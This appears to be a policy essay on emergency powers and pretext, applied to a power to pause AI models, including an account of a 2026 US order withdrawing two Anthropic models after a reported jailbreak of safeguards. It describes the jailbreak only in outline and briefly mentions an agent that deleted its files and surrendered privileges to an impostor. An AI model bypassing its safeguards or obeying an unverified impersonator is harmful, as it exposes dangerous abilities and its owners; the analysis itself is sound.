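Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over Covid-19 in March 2020, and later that month parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no fixed end date. Emergency rule lasted six years, except for a short gap, according to Topky.sk's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy*. In May 2022, as the pandemic was becoming a weaker justification, Orbán declared a new emergency over the war in neighboring Ukraine. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026), the opposition objected that he wanted it to avoid consulting parliament.

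Orbán's government went on to issue more than 170 decrees under the wartime emergency. The Hungarian news site Telex judged several of them difficult or nearly impossible to justify by the war. Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority throughout, so he could have passed nearly all of them as ordinary laws, but issuing decrees let him avoid notice and debate.

The arrangement ended through an election rather than a legal limit. Orbán lost on 12 April 2026, and his successor, Péter Magyar, let the emergency end on 14 May (Dayanc 2026, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*). Even Magyar, whose party had criticized the decrees, first asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May to give himself time to change the laws that depended on it. The new parliament instead passed an act on 9 May that made some emergency measures permanent, including a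 cap on fuel prices and deferred loan payments for farmers hit by frost or drought. It is hard to call this abuse, since elected members voted for it, but it shows how measures can outlast both the emergency and the government that declared it simply because people have come to rely on them.

Hungary's emergency regime had not returned by November, when *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the European Commission still had concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight. Those concerns are older than the pandemic. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a comparative report for the Israel Democracy Institute, dates Hungary's rapid slide toward autocracy from 2010, Orbán's first year back in office. Decree rule began ten years later, so it may have deepened the slide but cannot have started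 it.

### What the cross-national studies find

Three famous cases prove little about ordinary emergencies, because people remember them for going badly. Political scientists and economists have looked for better evidence by comparing many countries over many years.

The best-known result comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. The study identified erosion using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts. Their earlier summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), counts 54 episodes in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They matched these episodes to records of declared emergencies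 and controlled for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

The 75 percent figure is a relative increase. If two in a hundred democracies would otherwise start to decline in a given year (an invented baseline), three and a half would do so under emergency rule. The Figure is also inexact. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first version of the paper, put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. The earlier work also found that 86 percent of the democracies in which an emergency coincided with a significant decline went on to collapse. Little can be inferred from this about emergencies in general, because it counts only countries already in serious trouble.

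The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have asked whether the wording of emergency powers matters. They score each constitution on six points. Three concern how easily the executive can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent, and how many grounds the text allows. The other three concern what the executive gains by declaring one, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, or seize property and censor the press. They find that governments declare more emergencies where declaring one is easier. This is about the closest the literature comes to direct evidence that governments use a way around normal procedure more often when it is convenient, but it does not separate pretexts from real dangers that would have gone undeclared under a stricter constitution.

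A thesis from Vanderbilt University, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, concludes that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict abroad. If so, some leaders will help produce emergencies as well as exaggerate them. The thesis relies on differences in how specific constitutions are, because these create differences in emergency powers that should be unrelated to the current government's plans. This method works only if a constitution's specificity doesn't affect conflict in any other way, which is hard to check.

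Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives in natural disasters, using data on up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Governments do not cause earthquakes, which removes one obvious source of error in the comparison. After allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

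They read this as evidence that executives use the powers for their own ends. That may be right, but the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had actually declared an emergency. If the use of the powers were killing people, the extra deaths ought to appear mainly where governments used them. Another possible explanation is that countries with generous emergency clauses also tend to have worse disaster services, for reasons the data do not capture.

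Researchers disagree about how emergency powers affect terrorism. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries under a state of emergency suffer more subsequent attacks, while the Vanderbilt thesis finds that giving the executive more discretion helps against domestic terrorism but leads to overreach.

### Covid-19 as a natural experiment

The pandemic hit nearly every country within a few months, and by 10 May 2020 some 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt used this to examine whether the declarations depended on public health or on the political costs and benefits of declaring. They coded the declarations from news reports, requiring two independent sources for each, and matched them to a database of actions against journalists. They conclude that political incentives explain the declarations largely as they do in other emergencies,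 and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext for restricting the media.

Some of their examples show how a holder of emergency powers can escape review without openly refusing it. The Serbian constitution requires parliament to confirm a state of emergency. Four days before declaring one, the government banned gatherings of more than a hundred people, and it then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting. The ban was hard to attack because public health was a respectable reason for it.

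Other governments avoided declaring an emergency at all. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees instead, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments with broad decree powers treated them as a substitute for declaring an emergency. Attaching conditions to an emergency power may therefore fail to make it safe, because the holder may turn to an older power that has none. Dagan and Benvenisty describe a longer-lasting example in India, where the government's presidential orders amounted, in their view, to undeclared rule by decree.

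Yet the pandemic did not produce the worldwide collapse of democracy that many scholars expected. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites assessments that it brought no further autocratization in 2020 and had only a limited effect on the existing downward trend in 2021. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports a worse outcome, using an Economist Intelligence Unit index in which more than half of all countries' scores fell in 2020 and the global average fell from 5.37 to 5.28 in 2021. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an index that counts limits on movement and assembly as losses of freedom will fall during any lockdown, including one that ends on schedule.

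Where democracy weakened during the pandemic, it had often been weakening already. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites studies that make this case for El Salvador, Hungary and India, among others. It also reports a finding that the risk of backsliding was lower where the rule of law was stronger.

### Lawful abuse, unlawful emergencies and the ones that simply ended

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies after political turmoil were more often unlawful than those after natural disasters. Among emergencies declared over domestic events, there were more violations under constitutions that list more grounds for declaring one. This is surprising, since a longer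 list ought to be easier to satisfy.

Declarations that needed the approval of a second legislative chamber were more likely to be unlawful. Some increase would appear even if the requirement were purely beneficial, because each additional requirement is another rule to break. The finding therefore doesn't show that requiring the extra approval backfires.

Whether an emergency is abusive depends on its purpose, which no data set records reliably, so the 13 percent figure is not the rate of abuse. Emergency powers can be abused legally. Hindenburg's decree of July 1930 used powers that the constitution gave him, and most lawyers of the time accepted it. An emergency can also violate some formality while doing exactly what it should.

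The same gap weakens the 75 percent figure. Governments already inclined to abuse power may declare more emergencies, in which case the declaration would be a sign of that inclination and not the cause of the decline. Lührmann and Rooney make this point by comparing an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom as well as a danger.

Suppose we have data on 1,000 country-years, each covering one democracy for one year. In 100 of them the leader wants to dismantle democracy, and in the other 900 the leader does not. Leaders who want to dismantle democracy declare an emergency in 40 percent of their years, and other leaders do so in 10 percent. Suppose also that emergencies have no effect on whether democracy declines. It declines in 10 percent of the years under leaders who want to dismantle it and 2 percent of the years under other leaders, with or without an emergency.

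| | Country-years | Expected declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an emergency | 40 + 90 = 130 | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 | 4.5% |
| No emergency | 60 + 810 = 870 | 6 + 16.2 = 22.2 | 2.6% |

Democratic decline is about 75 percent more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies caused none of it. Controlling for wealth or inequality would remove this association only to the extent that those factors correlate with what leaders privately want.

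This weakens the claim that emergency powers destroy democracies, but it is much less reassuring about abuse. In the example, leaders with bad intentions account for 10 percent of the country-years but 31 percent of the declarations. If selection explains the whole correlation, then emergency powers do attract such leaders, which is the premise required for the argument against an unchecked bypass.

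A real crisis may also cause both the emergency declaration and the decline in democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* sets out three ways terrorism could damage a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and the rise of a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the second and third are more likely to do the harm than emergency powers are. Both could happen without a declaration.

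The type of crisis also seems to matter. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, but not to natural-disaster emergencies. An independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government made abuse less likely. But researchers at IGCC, a University of California institute, studied a wider group of nearly 100 democracies and found that repeated natural disasters can cause backsliding, especially where the state is weak. They blame emergency measures that are hard to reverse. Both findings could be true, since a flood may do less harm to democracy in a rich country with strong courts than in a poorer one.

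Researchers rarely study emergencies in which nothing went wrong. Finland declared one over Covid-19 in March 2020 and ended it in June. Spain's first pandemic emergency needed parliament's consent every fifteen days and also ended in June, after six extensions. South Korea's parliament voted down a declaration of martial law within hours in December 2024. No one appears to have counted how many emergencies end on time, and a count would not be simple. The United States has dozens of national emergencies that presidents renew every year, most of them the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners. These are not temporary, but few people would call them all abuses.

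Even without a count, the typical emergency declaration probably resembles Finland's more than Weimar Germany's. If half the world's governments can declare an emergency within four months and the trend in autocracy barely changes, the average declaration cannot be very dangerous. The danger seems to lie in a minority of cases, where the government was already trying to escape its opponents or where the emergency itself concerned those opponents.

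### Internet shutdowns

The closest existing parallel to an AI pause is a government order to shut down the internet, which also works through a small number of companies. The government tells telecom operators to cut mobile data or block a messaging service, and millions of people who haven't been accused of anything lose something they use every day.

Access Now, a digital-rights organization, publishes an annual count of internet shutdowns with a coalition of more than 366 groups. The latest edition, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), covers 2025. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* reports a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025*. The spread to new countries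 may have leveled off, however, since Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* puts the number of countries in 2024 at 55.

About a quarter of the shutdowns of 2025, 75 in 33 countries, were still running when 2026 began. Some had probably started in December and ended soon afterward, so this share doesn't measure how often temporary shutdowns become permanent.

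Officials usually give a reason that would justify an internet shutdown if it were true. Russian authorities have cited the threat of drones, and governments elsewhere have cited public order, false rumors and cheating in school exams. Access Now sees other purposes, such as silencing critics, punishing whole populations and hiding killings. *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026), its report on Eastern Europe and Central Asia, describes authorities using shutdowns during elections and political tension "under the pretext of national security". UNESCO also finds that governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections (UN Geneva, 2026). Conflict, however, was the most common trigger for the third year running.

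The main evidence of pretext is the timing. A shutdown that begins on election day and ends after the votes are counted is hard to explain as a defense against drones. The evidence is much weaker for a single shutdown in a war zone, because Ukraine does send drones into Russia, and an official can have both a sound military reason and a political one. Access Now also campaigns against shutdowns, so it is likely to read ambiguous cases unfavorably. Its count of shutdowns seems more trustworthy than its attribution of motives, although better monitoring may explain part of the increase.

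An internet shutdown also does its damage at once and hides the evidence. People who can't get online on election day can't vote on better information a month later, and they can't upload video of what the police are doing while the shutdown lasts. Review on day 5 makes the bypass acceptable when harm builds up slowly, but it does very little for them.

### What carries over to a power over a few AI companies

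The methods governments have used to avoid review of their emergency powers could be used in an AI pause almost unchanged. An agency director could empty the review panel, much as Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. She could cite safety as a reason to withhold test logs, as the Serbian government did when it kept parliament from meeting. She could also declare a new emergency, as happened in Hungary and in Michigan, where the governor declared one again in 2020 after the legislature had refused to extend the first. New grounds may be even easier to find with AI, since every new model brings new test results.

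The risk of abuse also depends on the kind of emergency. If Peltz is right, the emergencies to worry about are those caused by people, and an AI emergency would almost always be one of these. Everyone can see when a flood has receded, but there might be no obvious day on which the danger from an AI model had passed.

Internet shutdowns suggest that an order to pause AI would often harm people other than the company it targets. If many voters get their news through one company's model, taking it offline in the last week of a campaign would affect them whatever happens to the company later. The harm would be less than that of an internet shutdown if people could switch to another model, but about as bad if the order covered every model.

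The 75 percent figure does not apply to a power that can only stop AI systems, because the studies concern declarations that let governments rule by decree, censor newspapers and detain people. In Turkey, one of Lührmann and Rooney's examples, the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs after the failed coup of 2016. A director with only the power to stop AI systems has no army and cannot arrest anyone. She can do serious harm by ruining a company, favoring its competitors or using threats to extract concessions, but none of these would end a democracy by itself. This holds only while the power is limited to stopping AI. A governor who stops a model by declaring a general state of emergency also gains the wider powers.

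AI companies are also better able to defend themselves than most victims of emergency rule. Unlike the people on Sulla's proscription lists, a large developer can have lawyers in court the next day and get wide press coverage for its side of the story. But a company that needs government contracts or approval for its next model has reasons to settle quietly, and if it does, no judge examines whether the emergency was real. Small developers have less bargaining power, as do customers who were not party to the order.

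An election finally ended decree rule in Hungary. Voters might remove a government that had ruled by decree for six years, but very few would change their vote because an agency kept one company's model offline six months too long.

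## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 kept Anthropic's two newest models offline for about eighteen days. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Officials improvised by using export controls. People still disagree about whether the order was a sensible precaution, an honest mistake or a pretext.

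### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A user who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be able to use hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to give the public.

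Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak" that got past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

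Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. If the Anthropic source is right, the 90-minute deadline passed almost three hours before the company received any legal order. Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), instead describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the formal order.

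Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. the company had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the list had more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

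| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organizations on Lutnick's list |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### The legal tool and the dispute over remote use

The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, can use one to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary regulation usually needs public notice and a comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the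 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

An "is informed" letter also needs no approval from a second body. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement. Officials can therefore use such a letter as an emergency power without declaring an emergency.

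The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that fear in public information about the models' hacking abilities, but no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in every country.

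The larger dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law best fits the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power could run it. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

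Export law applies less clearly to the models' outputs. It covers information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count. But, as Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help build.

That leaves access, where BIS's own past guidance contradicts the government's position. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

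The government could reply that access can gradually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy. The same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, although an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

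Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Even a strong lawsuit does little to check an order this short, because most of the harm to customers is over before a court can rule on the merits.

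### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the government's account in a post the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. He also said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

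On the night of the order, Anthropic claimed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. It also said that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

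The two sides agree that Amazon found a bypass and that Fable 5 stayed on the market after Anthropic heard of it. It is less clear whether Anthropic "refused" to fix it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company initially took the position that this was not a real issue. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic would not withdraw the model on Friday but was willing to work on a fix.

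Anthropic has offered the more specific evidence about how serious the flaw was. Its later tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. But Anthropic had a large stake in the results of its tests, and it chose to show Moussouris the report.

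The comparison with other models also doesn't fully answer the government's worry. A simple flaw may be near the limit of what a weak model can find, but Fable 5 is much stronger. When it found the same flaw after a bypass, officials learned that its filter had a hole, and they could not know that Friday how large the hole was. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block a wide margin of probably harmless requests. If, as it also says, Amazon's method got into this margin without getting near the dangerous abilities behind it, the bypass was a poor reason for a recall.

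The government has been vaguer about the basis for the order. Kessler told the House committee that it rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, but the claim is Anthropic's own, made on the day it settled the dispute.

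### The suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected a different motive because the administration and Anthropic were already fighting over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk". The label, which no US business had received before, barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

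Tannenbaum (2026) explains in *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* that Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation before her was "illegal and baseless" and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, her evidence was that Trump and Hegseth had publicly tied the designation to what Anthropic had said, and that an internal Pentagon memo gave the company's contacts with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology, and that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if it had received notice and a chance to respond.

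On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

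Neither ruling settles the dispute over the June order, which a different department issued under a different law. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to the order. Still, Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, found it baffling that an administration willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China would cut off close allies from a model.

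Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A vendetta would explain why the government left other companies' models alone, but so would a sincere belief that no other model was comparable to Mythos, which is the reason an official gave. The government also soon intervened with a competitor. Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to.

Some evidence also points to a security concern unrelated to the Pentagon contract. Weeks earlier, officials had learned that Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to a foreign telecom company they suspected of links to China. They threatened export controls, and Anthropic says it cut off the company's access promptly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

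This weakens the charge that the government acted out of revenge, but it does not fully rebut the charge of pretext. If officials already wanted to restrict Mythos because they did not trust Anthropic's choice of partners, Amazon's report may only have given them an opportunity to do so. A stated emergency can be a pretext even when the real motive is a sincere worry about security.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate pretext from honest error:

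- **A technical assessment from before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.** If CAISI or another agency had examined Amazon's report and judged it serious, the order looks like an honest judgment even if the assessment was wrong. An assessment that officials commissioned afterward would look much worse.
- **What officials knew about other models.** Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Officials who never checked were careless. Officials who checked, found the same ability elsewhere and restricted only Anthropic would need another explanation.
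- **Internal messages.** Lin had a memo that connected the Pentagon's designation to Anthropic's speech. A similar message from Commerce or the White House about the June order would be strong evidence of retaliation. The absence of one would prove less, since people rarely write such things down.
- **The response to correction.** An honest official who learns that weaker models can do the same thing should at least reconsider. Anthropic made this argument on the first day and the controls stayed, but officials may have heard it and reasonably disagreed.

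Based on what is public so far, the order seems more likely to have been a hurried overreaction by officials who already distrusted the company than planned revenge. This is a guess about motives, though, and a single leaked memo could prove it wrong.

### Trigger, evidence, lifting and resumption

The legal trigger was an official's finding of "unacceptable risk", with no stated threshold for how capable a model or how serious a jailbreak had to be. An official gave something like a threshold only afterward, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. This was hard to reconcile with the executive order of 2 June, which had set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The episode fairly closely resembles the pandemic, when governments sometimes used older decree powers instead of declaring an emergency under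 stricter rules.

Anthropic is not in a perfect position to complain about the trigger, because two days before the order Amodei had published a proposal for government blocking power based on third-party assessment, with cybersecurity as one of its four risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that Amazon's report was ostensibly such an assessment. But Amodei had also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and nothing in the June procedure served that purpose. Amazon's researchers may have been right about the flaw, but Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it, so someone with no stake in the outcome should have checked their work.

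Such a check would probably have taken only hours, since it meant running the same test on a few public models. Anthropic says that many weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. The company did get notice and a chance to reply in June, but only in hurried phone calls, and it says the government would not describe the evidence. Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and officials could argue that attackers might find the same method over the weekend. That risk was a reason to run the test on Friday afternoon, before sending the letter.

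Officials also gave at least four accounts of what would end the pause. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Lutnick's letter was about diversion to foreign military intelligence. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak and perhaps change its attitude, but it could not secure the government's computers, so it could not know whether it had the power to end the pause.

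Lutnick imposed the controls, relaxed them and withdrew them, each time by letter. On 26 June he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. By September he said that the administration trusted the company and that "they've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). His remark could mean that Anthropic had reduced the risk, or only that it had become more cooperative.

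Some of the conditions for resumption concerned the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which makes the model slightly less useful. If Anthropic is right that other public models do the same work freely, users lost that usefulness for very little benefit.

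Other conditions went well beyond the flaw. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable new models. It had cooperated on testing for nearly two years and may have thought these terms reasonable, but it agreed to them while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Spencer Fane observes that the letter also left Lutnick's department free to reimpose the controls, with no defined criteria and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

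When a congressman asked what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The end of the license requirement did not fully restore Anthropic's freedom to choose its customers. On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, at home and abroad, could use Mythos 5.

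## Who may trigger a pause, and on what evidence

In June one official decided that the danger was unacceptable, relying on a test by one of Anthropic's competitors. Perez would divide the dispute over that decision into three legal questions that apply to any power to stop something. Who may stop what, and under what conditions? What evidence is enough? And whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop? *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave the first two unclear.

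### Authority, evidence and standing

Any bystander may press an escalator's red emergency stop button based on what they see, and the law deals with misuse afterward. London's transport byelaws, for example, impose a fine on anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

But a power to stop is little use if people don't know they have it. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. In Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons after Steven McCluskey's death. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. This is only one case, but riders had the same authority to stop the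 escalator both times.

The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry detonators, small charges that exploded when a train ran over them. Any of these workers could lay one on the track, and a driver who heard it explode had to stop without first asking whether his colleague was right. If no further signal came, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

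Passengers have less authority. On modern trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop, because passengers can leave more safely at a platform than in a tunnel. A passenger's knowledge therefore gives the driver a reason to act, but not a conclusive one.

This division works only if the driver answers. In 2013 a faulty motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw almost no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An engineer at an AI company who reports a danger and gets no answer may likewise go around her managers, perhaps to a journalist.

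Perez finds all three questions harder to answer for AI agents. Knowledge is as scattered as control, and the company whose product is in question holds most of the evidence. Orders can also be forged. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A law that specifies who may order a stop should therefore also give the recipient a way to verify the order.

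The evidence required should depend on how much the order covers. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Every 737 MAX shared a design, so two crashes were a good reason to worry about all of them. By contrast, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. He faulted the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. By the same reasoning, a flaw in Lark 3 is evidence against every copy of Lark 3, but much weaker evidence against another company's model.

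### Who could hold the trigger

The following comparison is rough. The times assume that the holder already has legal authority and that somebody has noticed a problem.

| Holder | Time to act | Knowledge | Motive | Who might capture the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee | Minutes | Sees the model directly but little else | Fear for her job, sometimes a grudge | A rival, a foreign government or the model itself |
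| Company leadership | Hours | The fullest picture of the model | Reluctance to lose revenue | Investors |
| Independent technical body | Hours to days | Good if it has access | Its reputation for being right | The companies that supply and later hire its staff |
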